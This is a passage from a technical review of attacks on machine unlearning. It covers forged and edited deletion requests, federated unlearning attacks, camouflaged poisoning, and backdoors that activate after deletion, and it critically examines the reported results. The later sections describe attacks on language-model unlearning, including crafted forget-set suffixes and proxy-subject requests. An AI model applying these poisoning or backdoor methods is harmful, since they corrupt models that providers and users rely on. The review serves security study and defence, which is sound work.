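The main test of exact unlearning used five small networks, each trained on a separate shard of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack tried to make the networks' majority vote label birds as dogs. The attacker first edited images in three shards, the minimum needed to control the vote if the other two networks remain correct. This attack succeeded in 52.5% of attempts with 4% of the images edited, 75% with 6%, and 97.5% with 10%. When the attacker could edit images in all five shards, editing 4% succeeded in 72% of attempts.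 Random noise of the same size worked poorly.

These figures come from only the first five target images in the test set. The reported standard errors match 40 attempts per setting, which would be eight per image. Repeating the attack on one image shows whether it is reliable for that image but says little about other birds, and the standard errors don't include this uncertainty. The budgets are also large. Six per cent of the images is 720 if it refers to the three attacked shards, or 1,200 if it refers to all five.

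One test used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with the target image and both classes chosen at random. The attack succeeded in 62.5% of attempts with 8% of the training images edited and the edit limit doubled to 16/255. This isn't directly comparable with the SISA result, because the provider used first-order unlearning and the network was larger, but it suggests that 97.5% is too high an estimate for an arbitrary target.

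The edits can also affect other predictions. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 dog and fish images, increasing the share of edited images from 6% to 8% raised the attack's success rate under first-order unlearning from 77.5% to 97.5%. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 88% to 77%, which would make the more successful attack easier to notice.

For the black-box test, Qian and colleagues edited 8% of the CIFAR-10 images, designing the edits on one type of network and using them against another. The table includes the cases where both networks were of the same type.

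| Network used to design the edits | Success against ResNet-18 | Success against VGG-16 | Success against MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 56% | 89% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 71% | 93% |
| MobileNetV2 | 58% | 43% | 85% |

Edits designed on VGG-16 worked better against the other two networks than against VGG-16. MobileNetV2 was vulnerable whichever network the attacker used to design the edits, so keeping the network type secret would have done very little to protect it. The attacker still needs the training images they ask to edit.

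### Why retraining doesn't undo an edit

When a provider honours a request to correct a record, it replaces the old version in the training set with the new one. Retraining then removes the old version's influence, and the model learns from the new one. The attack on SISA works because the provider retrains each affected shard's model on data the attacker wrote.

In the five-point regression, editing a record can change a prediction much more than deleting it. Suppose the owner of (3, 3) asks the provider to correct the input from 3 to 8 and leave the value at 3. The refitted line is y = 1.33 + 0.33x, and the prediction at x = 8 falls from 4.6 to 4.0. Deleting the same record would lower it by only 0.06. The edit has a larger effect because it puts a low value at the target input, while a deletion can only remove an existing point.

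If the provider applies the second-order update with the full-data Hessian, the edit does more harm than it would under full retraining, lowering the prediction by 0.88 to 3.72. The update overshoots because the old Hessian lacks the curvature that the record adds at its new position, whereas for single deletions the same update undershoots. The edited data accounts for 0.60 of the drop and the algorithm for 0.28, so full retraining would prevent about a third of the damage.

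### Edits in a federated model

FedMUA, by Chen and colleagues, applies the same principle to a model that several organisations train together. The attacking client uses the influence function to find which of its own records most reduce the loss on another client's target, and keeps a group of these that share one label. It then edits their features to move them towards the target's, and asks the server to unlearn the difference.

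The limit on the edits is looser than in Qian and colleagues' attack. In the main experiments, a record could move by as much as its full distance from the target, so it could become an exact copy of the target with a different label, even though the request formally only corrects some features. Chen and colleagues rejected direct changes to the labels because a server could easily detect them. When they reduced the limit to 60% of the full distance, the success rate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from 75–90% to 60–65%.

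Two parts of the paper's explanation appear to conflict. Records that reduce the loss at the target usually share its label, but moving those records towards the target causes an error only if their label is different. Either the group with a common label comes from another class and still reduces the target's loss, or the attack works in a way the paper doesn't describe.

The success rates below are averages over two federated unlearning methods and four rules for combining the clients' updates, three of them designed to withstand malicious clients. The last column shows how often federated unlearning caused an error on the target without an attack.

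| Dataset | Success, similar data across clients | Success, dissimilar data across clients | Errors without an attack, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| MNIST | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | – | 0.01 |
| Credit Score | 0.55 | – | 0.01 |

In these experiments, two of the 10 or 20 clients were malicious and worked together. With one attacker among 20 clients, the success rate was just over 60% on CIFAR-10 and only 10% on MNIST. It also fell as more honest clients joined, because their updates diluted the attacker's. But the number of edits was small. If 20 clients share CIFAR-10's training images equally, 0.3% of one client's data is about eight images. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a check on general performance would probably miss the attack.

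The attack has its lowest success rate on Credit Score, which is the closest of the five datasets to the bank example that motivates the paper. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's numerical and categorical features, which are harder to manipulate than pixels. The success rate counts any wrong label, so the 0.55 on Credit Score doesn't show how often the attacker achieved the stated goal of changing customers' high ratings to low ones.

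The influence formula also counts against the claim that the attack needs only black-box access. It requires the gradient of the loss at the target, the gradients at the attacker's own records and a Hessian, all calculated from the parameters of the shared model that each client downloads. The attacker therefore has white-box access to the shared model, though not to the other clients' data or local models. The results don't show what an outsider who can only query a credit-scoring service could do.

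FedMUA also compares edits with deletions. Chen and colleagues adapted the 2023 deletion attack by Zhao and colleagues to the federated setting, where it had almost no success on MNIST and a success rate of only about 20% on CIFAR-10. When one client's contribution is deleted, similar records at other clients can compensate for it, but they would not be expected to cancel the false information that an edit adds.

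### Planting data before choosing a target

*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents DDPA, which lets an attacker choose which prediction to change when requesting deletions, rather than before training. The attacker first plants several groups of records in the training data. Each group pulls the model's parameters in a different direction, so deleting some or all of it pushes them the opposite way. By combining deletions from different groups, the attacker can move the parameters towards values that make the model misclassify the chosen input.

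The groups have to pull the model's parameters in well-spread directions. Zhou and colleagues arrange them as the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises an equilateral triangle to more dimensions, and centre it so that the pulls balance. A straight line has only two parameters, an intercept and a slope, so three groups at equal angles are enough to push them in any direction. Steering d parameters in every direction takes at least d + 1 groups. An attacker can't plant that many for a network with millions of parameters, so the method can steer such a network in only a small part of the possible directions. It can still succeed, because many different parameter changes will make the network misclassify the same image.

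A second difficulty is that the loss of a deep network is uneven, so a deletion may not change the parameters as planned. DDPA therefore places its groups around data points where the loss is nearly convex, which makes the effect of a deletion more predictable. In tests, leaving out either this step or the simplex reduced the success rate.

When planted data made up 5% of the CIFAR-100 training set, DDPA caused none of the intended errors before the deletions. Afterwards, it succeeded in 88% to 92% of attempts, depending on the unlearning method. It averaged 90% across the five methods, compared with 86% for Zhao and colleagues' 2023 attack, so its advantage is small when the attacker knows the target from the start. The model's test accuracy started at only about 48% and fell to about 44% after first-order unlearning.

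The difference was much larger in a test with up to 20 possible target classes, where DDPA reached up to 88.3% and the weakest competing attack fell to 5.9%. However, Zhou and colleagues made the other attacks divide their budget among all the possible targets, reasoning that these attacks must fix a target in advance. That is true of attacks that plant data for one purpose, but the 2023 deletion attack plants nothing and chooses its records after training, when the attacker already knows the target. DDPA's real advantage is that the attacker can reuse one planted set against several targets without access to anyone else's training data. The attacker must still know the model's architecture and its parameters at the time of the request.

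### Changing the confidence but not the label

An attack can also do harm without changing any predicted label. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* targets the certainty given with a model's prediction.

A two-label classifier often calculates the probability of the winning label as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is that label's lead in score over the other. A lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62%. If staff review every decision below 80%, an attack that reduces the lead from 2 to 0.5 sends a routine application to manual review without changing its label. An attack that increases the lead is probably more dangerous, because it can keep staff from reviewing a wrong decision that they would have caught.

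In the credit-rating version of the five-point regression, deleting (3, 3) lowers the score at x = 8 from 4.60 to 4.54. The customer keeps the high rating, but the margin above 4.5 shrinks by more than half. An operator whose staff act on confidence levels should therefore compare scores as well as labels before and after each deletion.

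## Requests to forget data the model was never trained on

Unlike the correction requests in the previous section, a forged request doesn't have to start from a record in the training data. It can do harm if the service accepts uploaded forget sets without checking them against the training data.

A request to forget data that was never in the training set has no effect under retraining, but approximate unlearning methods subtract the estimated influence of any data submitted. Since the model never learned from this data, there is no influence to remove, and the update moves the model away from its best fit.

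### One invented record

Suppose someone asks the provider of the five-point regression to forget the record (8, −5.4). The line predicts 4.6 at x = 8, so the invented record has a residual of −10 and a gradient of (10, 80). The second-order update with the full-data Hessian changes the intercept and slope by

$$H^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 80 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.2 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

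The new line is y = 0.2 + 1.2x, and the prediction at x = 8 rises from 4.6 to 9.8. Deleting up to three genuine records and retraining could raise the prediction to at most 8.0. One step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise it to 11.1.

The shift is proportional to the invented residual. A record at x = 8 has an alignment of 0.52 with the target, so an invented residual e changes the prediction by −0.52e. For example, a residual of +10 lowers the prediction by 5.2, to −0.6. An attacker who wants a particular price can therefore calculate what value to invent.

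If the request form rejects values outside the range of the training data, 1 to 5, the attack takes longer but still works. Forgetting (8, 1) raises the prediction to 6.47. The record now fits the line worse, so a second identical request has a larger effect and raises the prediction to 9.32.

The attacker can also choose the invented input so that another customer's prediction doesn't change. A record at x = 9 has zero alignment with x = 2, so forgetting (9, −3.67) raises the prediction at x = 8 to 9.8 and leaves the prediction at x = 2 at 2.2.

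Dividing by 1 − h_i makes the update exact for a genuine deletion, but here it would make the damage worse, raising the prediction to 15.4. Calculating the update from the retain set helps. At the best fit, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero, so for a genuine deletion the forget set's gradient is minus the retain set's, and the provider can use either. After a forged request, the retain set is still all five records. Their total gradient is zero, so an update based on it leaves the line where it was. The provider needs the original data for this, and a deep network's gradients rarely add up to exactly zero.

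### Altered photographs

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* studies a company that hosts a model someone else trained and can't use the original training data. The company holds only a test set and unlearns whatever images its users upload. The attacker once contributed genuine images of one class but now uploads altered copies. They can query the model and see its class probabilities. The paper calls the result over-unlearning, meaning the model loses more accuracy than it would have if the attacker had uploaded the genuine images.

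The simpler of its two methods blends each image with one from another class, so that the model also forgets something about that class. When the attacker uploaded 400 CIFAR-10 airplanes blended half and half with cats, accuracy on cats fell by 1.4 percentage points more than after an honest request. With 2,000 blended airplanes, the extra drop was 8.1 points. Blending had no measurable effect on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

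The other method, pushing, makes small changes to an image's pixels to move it towards the boundary between two classes. The attacker changes a pixel slightly, queries the model to see how the probabilities change, and repeats, stopping just short of the boundary or just past it. When a network classifies an image confidently, the loss gradient for that image is very small, so forgetting it changes the model little. Near the boundary the gradient is larger, much as the invented regression record had a large residual, so forgetting the image changes the model more.

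The table shows overall test accuracy when the provider used a first-order update that replaces the uploaded images with random noise.

| Dataset and images uploaded | Before unlearning | Honest request | Pushed short of the boundary | Pushed past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 79.8% | 79.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 79.8% | 78.7% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 51.1% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
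| STL-10, 200 | 56.6% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the drop in accuracy was in the class that the images came from. Accuracy on airplanes was 87.8% before unlearning, 81.7% after an honest request to forget 400 images, and about 29.5% after the attack. With 2,000 pushed images, it fell to about 2%. The effect depended heavily on the model. On a ResNet, another common type of image network, 400 pushed images lowered overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

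### Forget sets built to do damage

Huang and colleagues made the damage itself the attacker's objective. If U(θ*, X) is the model that the provider would produce after unlearning the images X, the attacker solves

$$\max_X \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big(U(\theta^*, X)\big),$$

where the loss is the one on the retain set. Like Qian and colleagues' attacker, the white-box attacker simulates the provider's unlearning step and adjusts the pixels accordingly, here to raise the resulting loss. The black-box attacker sees only the loss after each trial deletion. They add a small random pattern to the images, then subtract it, and use the difference between the two losses to estimate which way to go.

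The provider unlearned by gradient ascent with one pass over the forget set, which at these sizes is a single step. After honest requests, the CIFAR-10 model had an average accuracy of 98% to 99% on the retain set and 87% to 88% on test images. The next table gives the average drop in retain-set accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with an honest request of the same size.

| Images in the forget set | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
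|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

On ImageNet, the black-box attack did better than the white-box attack with ten images. A white-box attacker could also run the black-box search, so the white-box result of 32.0 probably reflects a poor search rather than the most damage such an attacker could do. The paper's headline figures are also hard to reconcile with its detailed results. It reports that black-box attacks reduced CIFAR-10 test accuracy to 8.5%, but the largest drop it lists is 38 points, which would leave accuracy at roughly 50%.

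Two variants of gradient ascent are designed to protect the rest of the model, one by also lowering the loss on the retain set and the other by keeping the model's outputs on that set close to the original ones. Neither stopped the white-box attack. An attacker who planned for the wrong variant still caused drops of 91 to 94 points with 20 images in the most successful runs. Gradient ascent and both variants raise the loss on the forget set, so these results don't extend to other kinds of unlearning.

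The attacker doesn't need any training images either. On CIFAR-10, the black-box attack lowered accuracy by 67 points with ten images when it started from random pixels, compared with at most 42 points when it started from real training images. But a person who looked at the random pixels would be unlikely to mistake them for a photograph.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a forged request can ruin a simple linear classifier whose unlearning method is exact for genuine requests. The classifier's parameters are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label y_i of +1 or −1:

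$$\hat h = \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

To forget a record, the provider subtracts its term from the sum, which leaves exactly the classifier that the other records would have produced. The attacker shifts each uploaded input by a small distance ε along ĥ, forwards if its label is +1 and backwards if it is −1. For each shifted record, the provider therefore subtracts an extra vector of length ε along ĥ from the classifier.

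If the n training inputs have length one and are nearly at right angles to one another, ĥ has length about √n. Once the attacker has submitted more than √n/ε altered records, the classifier points in the opposite direction and gets every record in the retain set wrong. With 100 training records and ε = 0.5, the attacker needs just over 20 altered records. The proof requires far more features than records, and Huang and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly explain their results on neural networks.

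### Evidence of harm to chosen inputs

These image attacks mainly reduce overall accuracy or accuracy on one class. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* suggests that an attacker could lower accuracy on a chosen class by mixing its features into images of another class, but its blending experiments offer little support for this. The largest drop was 8.1 points, on cats. A weaker blend aimed at birds, horses or ships lowered accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points, even with 2,000 images.

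Pushing gave the attacker some control over which wrong label the model gave. The researchers moved airplane images towards the boundary between airplanes and cats, then checked 878 test airplanes that the model had originally classified correctly. After an honest request to forget 2,000 images, the model classified 5 of them as cats. After the attack, it classified 378 as cats and 214 as ships. When the attack used 400 images, the model classified only 25 as cats.

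Huang and colleagues' class attack is more selective because it limits the damage to other classes, and it still caused large losses on the chosen class. But neither paper tests an attack that changes the prediction for one image and leaves similar images alone, and neither tests a regression model. The five-point example shows that an attacker can easily be this precise with a linear model if they know its Hessian. It is an open question how precise they could be with a deep network that predicts prices.

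### When the request is free text

An image service can check a deletion request by comparing the uploaded image with its stored images. With a language model, there may be no single record to match, because people may describe what they want forgotten in their own words and the model may have learned it from many documents.

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that unlearning can still work when the supplied text is incomplete, rewritten or watermarked. This helps honest users, who seldom know the exact wording in the training data. The paper warns that attackers could exploit the same tolerance by submitting low-quality or malicious text. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, notes that providers can't easily guarantee the quality of text users supply.

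*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* targets 20 individual inputs that the model first answered correctly. The attacker wants a wrong answer with reasoning that seems to support it, since a mismatch between the two would be easy to spot. For each target, the attacker writes a false answer and matching reasoning, and the objective A measures how likely the model is to produce this text. The objective gives extra weight to words that steer the reasoning, such as "excellent" when the false answer is that a review is positive, because the optimisation would otherwise be spread over too many words in a long text.

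The attacker then adds the same 20-token string δ (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes) to every text s_i in the forget set, and chooses the string to maximise

$$\cos\Big( \nabla_\theta A(\theta^*),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(s_i + \delta, \theta^*) \Big).$$

Gradient ascent moves the parameters in the direction of the second term. If A also rises in that direction, the provider's own update carries out the attack. In the black-box version, the attacker uses a substitute model trained on similar public data and submits texts from that data. The request is forged because the target model need not have been trained on these texts. An attempt counts as successful only if the answer is wrong and a separate language model judges the reasoning consistent with that answer.

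A cruder attack is to send many unlearning requests in a short time. In the threat model of *FIT to Forget* (2026), the attacker poses as an ordinary user, and the repeated updates damage knowledge well beyond the forget set until the model is useless. *SoK* also finds that quality declines quickly when a provider unlearns one batch after another, and mentions unlearning all the requested data together each time as an alternative.

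### Harming a subject that no request names

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* describes an attack that uses only legitimate requests to target a language model's knowledge of one subject, such as a brand or a demographic group. The attacker asks the provider to remove other subjects, called proxies, whose internal representations overlap with the target's. The provider removes the proxies correctly and checks that they are gone, but has no reason to check the target.

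To find proxies, the attacker puts the names of the target and of many removable subjects into the same question templates and records the model's internal activity at each name, layer by layer. Raw activity is similar for almost any two names, so the attacker rescales it to remove the patterns shared by all the names. Two subjects count as overlapping if the cosine similarity of their rescaled activity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. The attacker discards subjects that overlap with the target in very few layers, because the overlap may be chance, and those that overlap in very many, because removing them would damage the model broadly. The attacker then uses the most similar of the remaining subjects as proxies.

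The experiments used 100,000 removable subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers asked each model what a subject is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average scores fell after unlearning by gradient ascent. The random requests removed the same number of subjects.

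| Model | Target subjects | Fall for targets, chosen proxies | Fall for targets, random requests | Fall for unrelated subjects, chosen proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General facts | 0.344 | 0.023 | 0.172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical terms | 0.325 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Demographic groups | 0.569 | 0.060 | 0.093 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General facts | 0.145 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medical terms | 0.242 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
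| Qwen 2.5 7B | Demographic groups | 0.276 | 0.063 | 0.054 |

The choice of proxies matters. The damage is less selective for general facts, where unrelated subjects lost about half as much as the targets. The paper acknowledges that its comparison with random requests matches the number of subjects removed but not how thoroughly the model forgot them.

The evidence that overlap explains the damage is weaker than the evidence that the damage occurs. In one analysis of Llama, a target's name and its proxy's name had a similarity of 0.9996 on their own but only 0.26 inside a question, compared with 0.13 for a target and an unrelated subject. The proxies are also somewhat similar in meaning to their targets, with an average semantic similarity of 0.66 between their names. Without the same figure for random pairs, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from removing related subjects.

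Some of the resulting errors would be easy to notice. One attacked model answered a question about Nintendo by repeating the word "known", and another answer described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film. Other errors were more plausible. For example, one model refused to describe Nintendo as a medical technology provider before the attack, but did so afterwards, citing the Wii Balance Board.

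An attacker who can't see inside the model can use a related model to choose proxies. Proxies chosen with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's target scores by 0.09 to 0.17. Those chosen with a 14-billion-parameter model lowered them by 0.15 to 0.29, close to the white-box results. Using sixteen proxies per target instead of one increased the drop from 0.12 to 0.42 on Llama but made almost no difference on Qwen.

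The proxies' and targets' scores fall together, so the provider can't avoid the problem by unlearning more gently. In a test on Llama, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the proxies' scores by 0.03 and the targets' by 0.07, while eight passes lowered them by 0.80 and 0.86. The paper's method for repairing the target afterwards restored most of the lost knowledge, but in the worst case it also raised the proxies' average score from 0.29 to 0.59, which undid much of the deletion the provider had agreed to.

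The attacker's freedom of choice is the least realistic part of the design. Even the smallest experiment allowed requests about any of 10,000 subjects, but a person using a legal right to erasure can normally ask only about their own data. A large group of requesters, or a company with many brands, would have more to choose from. The paper adds that ordinary users could cause the same damage by accident. Such accidents would probably be small in most cases, since random requests caused an average fall of 0.05 for the targets, compared with 0.33 for chosen proxies.

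## Backdoors and poisoned data that take effect only after a deletion

Full retraining protects against forged deletion requests, but not against an attacker who contributes two kinds of record to the training data: poison, which causes an error, and camouflage, which hides that error. After the provider trains and tests the model, the attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage. The request is genuine, because the records are in the training set and belong to the attacker. If the provider retrains without them, the poison is still in the training data, and the new model makes the error.

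An attacker could add poisoned data without camouflage, but the provider's tests might then expose the error before the model is deployed. Camouflage gets the model past those tests and lets the attacker choose when the error starts.

### Two records that cancel out

Suppose an attacker adds (8, 14.6) and (8, −5.4) to the five-point regression before training. The line predicts 4.6 at x = 8, so the two records have residuals of +10 and −10 and gradients of (−10, −80) and (10, 80). The gradients sum to zero, so the original line is still the best fit to all seven records. Every prediction stays the same, so no test of the model's predictions can reveal the pair.

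The attacker then asks the provider to delete (8, −5.4). Retraining on the other six records gives the line y = 0.61 + 0.93x, and the prediction at x = 8 rises from 4.6 to 8.0. The deletion formula gives the same increase. The deleted record lies at the target input, so its alignment with the target equals its leverage, 0.255 among the seven records, and the change is 0.255 × 10/0.745 = 3.42. Deleting (8, 14.6) instead would lower the prediction by the same amount, to 1.2, so the attacker can decide after training whether to raise or lower the price.

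A provider who applies the second-order update with the full-data Hessian gets a prediction of 7.15, about three quarters of the full change.

Deleting (10, 5) from the original data also raises the prediction to 8.0, but only that record's owner can request the deletion. The planted pair lets anyone who can contribute two records have the same effect. An auditor would find the pair immediately by applying the deletion formula to all seven records, but would miss it by checking only the original five.

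The values 14.6 and −5.4 are far outside the original range of 1 to 5, so a simple range check would reject them. The attacker can stay within the range by using more camouflage. One record at (8, 1) has a residual of −3.6, and nine records at (8, 5) have residuals of 0.4 each, which cancel it. Deleting all nine lowers the prediction by 27%, to 3.37. The first deletion lowers it by 0.04 and the ninth by 0.42, because identical records amplify one another's effect.

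### Camouflage for one photograph

Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, credit *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) with the first demonstration of camouflaged poisoning. That attack aims at one chosen photograph and relies on gradient matching. The attacker makes small changes δ_i to ordinary training images x_i, keeps their correct labels y_i, and tries to maximise

$$\cos\Big( \nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, y_{\text{wrong}}),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \Big),$$

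where x_t is the target photograph. As with Qian and colleagues' edits, the altered images then affect training much as the mislabelled target would. The attacker makes the camouflage in the same way, but matches it to the gradient for the target's correct label.

In a classifier that separates two classes with a single score, the gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions, like those of the planted pair in the regression. With more classes, they are only approximately opposite. A deep network's gradients also change as it trains, so the camouflage has to counteract the poison throughout training, not just at the final parameters.

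Accounts differ on what this attacker needs to know. Alam and colleagues classify the attack as white-box, while Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the type of network and the training procedure. Either way, the attacker has to choose the target photograph before training.

### A backdoor hidden by correct labels

A backdoor lets the attacker choose the target later, because any input that carries the trigger gets the attacker's label. In *UBA-Inf* (2024), Huang, Mao and Zhong start with an existing backdoor and use influence functions to design camouflage that suppresses it. Their attacker doesn't need access to the provider's model but needs extra data to train a substitute.

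Alam and colleagues do without the substitute. Their attacker adds a trigger Δ to some images and gives them the wrong label, for example "airplane". The camouflage consists of other images with the same trigger, a little random noise and their correct labels:

$$m_i = (x_i + \Delta) + \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The poison samples train the model to predict "airplane" when the trigger is present, and the camouflage samples train it to ignore the trigger. Alam and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that trains on photographs collected from the web. An attacker could plant images on websites where such a company collects them, without querying its model.

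They tested four triggers and used SISA to delete the camouflage. The table gives the average share of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Poison only | Poison and camouflage | After deleting the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

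After the deletion, the attack's success rate returns almost exactly to its level without camouflage, as expected from exact unlearning. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes in most cases. With enough camouflage, the model also passes three standard backdoor detectors before the deletion.

The attack needs a lot of planted data. These results use five camouflage images for every poisoned one. With equal numbers, the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 was still between 52% and 63% before the deletion. The trigger that needs the least data, a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, requires poisoned images equal to 1% of the clean data and camouflage images equal to 5%. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that means 500 poisoned images and a request to delete 2,500 camouflage images. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image requires 10% poisoned images and 50% camouflage,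 so the attacker would have to supply more than a third of all the training data and then request the deletion of 25,000 images.

The noise seems to matter less than the labels. With the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate while hidden was 17.70% at the best noise level and 20.55% at a hundredth of that level. Nearly all the suppression therefore comes from training the model on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, which takes no technical skill. However, the poisoned images have wrong labels, so a person looking at them would notice errors such as a frog labelled "airplane".

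### Deleting ordinary images to strengthen a trigger

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024), dispense with camouflage. Their attacker contributes a large number of ordinary images and later deletes a chosen few. One version of the attack plants no poison at all. The attacker searches for the trigger τ and the deletions together, with a switch ω_j equal to 1 if record j is to be deleted:

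$$\min_{\omega,\,\tau}\ \alpha \sum_k \ell(x_k, y_k; \theta_u) + \beta \sum_k \ell(x_k + \tau, y_{\text{target}}; \theta_u) + \gamma \sum_j \omega_j.$$

The first term keeps the unlearned model accurate on ordinary images, the second makes it assign the attacker's label to images containing the trigger, and the third limits the number of deletions. A bound on τ keeps the trigger faint.

In the other version, the attacker chooses the trigger in advance and hides it in a few correctly labelled images of the target class. These images create a weak link in the model between the trigger and the label, and the deletions strengthen it. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with first-order unlearning. Accuracy before any deletion was about 91% in both cases.

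| Attacker's share of the training data | Success without poison | Accuracy afterwards | Success with 1% poison | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 58.4% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 73.9% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 86.3% | 79.4% |

The attacker deleted between 1.6% and 4.1% of the training set in these tests. But every attacker in the table owned at least 5,000 images, and one owned half the data. The poisoned version was not well hidden, since the trigger already worked on 37.4% of images before any deletion.

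For the version without poison, the baseline of random deletions combined with a random trigger succeeded only about 2% of the time. This shows that the optimisation works, but not how much of the effect comes from the deletions. The optimised trigger may work partly as an ordinary adversarial example, so it should also have been tested on the original model.

The choice of unlearning algorithm matters less. The attack succeeded 68% to 78% of the time when the attacker planned for one approximate method and the provider used another. An attacker who could only query the model did worse, succeeding 22% to 65% of the time without poison and 49% to 77% with it, depending on the types of network involved. Against SISA, Liu and colleagues tested only the poisoned version, with 3% poison and an attacker who knew the shard models and which shards held their data. The attack still did better than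 random deletions.

They also mixed the attacker's requests with random requests from ordinary users, a situation that Jasiorski and colleagues had left open. This weakened the attack slightly but didn't stop it. When 60% of the deletions came from other people, about 75% of triggered images still received the attacker's label, compared with 88% in a similar test with only the attacker's requests.

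*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* describes an attack that puts a trigger into images from two classes, the target class and a very different one. All the images are correctly labelled, so the model learns conflicting associations for the trigger. The attacker then asks the provider to forget clean versions of the images from the other class. Unlearning weakens the trigger's link to that class but leaves its link to the target class in place.

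With about 5% of CIFAR-10's training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 28.3% of images before the deletion, although the paper gives 39.1% elsewhere. After the deletion, it worked on 78.2% to 92.7%, depending on which of five approximate unlearning methods the provider used. The attacker had to select which images to poison in order to hide the trigger. When the attacker poisoned random images instead, the trigger already worked 86.3% of the time before the deletion, and 81.1% afterwards.

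The paper reports much better results than the 2024 attack with poison, but the comparison is uneven because its own results use about 5% poison and the 2024 results use 0.5%. The experiments also did not include retraining, and some of the unlearning methods clearly removed too much. Fisher forgetting, for instance, reduced accuracy on the deleted images from 78.8% to zero. A retrained model would normally still recognise most of them, unless the request had covered an entire class.

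### Correct labels and matching records

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, set two conditions that a careful provider might enforce. Every planted image must have its correct label, and the attacker may request deletion only of images that they submitted and the provider used in training. The researchers point out that the attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* fails the second condition, because the clean images in its deletion requests are not the ones the attacker submitted.

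The attack uses two generators, small networks that calculate changes to an image. One produces a faint trigger tailored to each image. It is trained to make triggers that do nothing before unlearning and work afterwards. The training also penalises triggers that fool a clean model, which addresses the objection to the 2024 attack that used no poisoned data.

The other generator produces the camouflage. Let g_bd be the gradient of the loss for a triggered image with the attacker's label, and g_c the gradient for the corresponding camouflage image with its correct label. The generator minimises

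$$L_{\text{opp}} = 1 + \cos(g_c, g_{bd}),$$

which reaches zero when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This is the condition that the planted pair in the five-point regression satisfies. A further term discourages camouflage that itself looks like the target class to a model that has learned the trigger.

The attacker trains a substitute model on the planted data, simulates the provider's unlearning, adjusts both generators based on the results, and repeats. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the data included about 500 poison images (1%) and about 1,500 camouflage images (3%). The attacker asked the provider to delete only 250 of the camouflage images. The researchers also re-ran two earlier attacks under the same conditions, adapting *UBA-Inf* to use correct labels and restricting the other attack to deleting images from the training set.

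| Unlearning method | Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Zhao and colleagues | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39% | 90.82% |
| SISA | *UBA-Inf*, adapted | 14.69% | 89.32% | 92.24% | 91.04% |
| SISA | *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, adapted | 15.78% | 76.73% | 88.57% | 88.69% |
| First-order | Zhao and colleagues | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |
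| First-order | *UBA-Inf*, adapted | 17.36% | 54.09% | 90.39% | 84.59% |
| First-order | *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, adapted | 21.28% | 39.45% | 88.84% | 72.18% |

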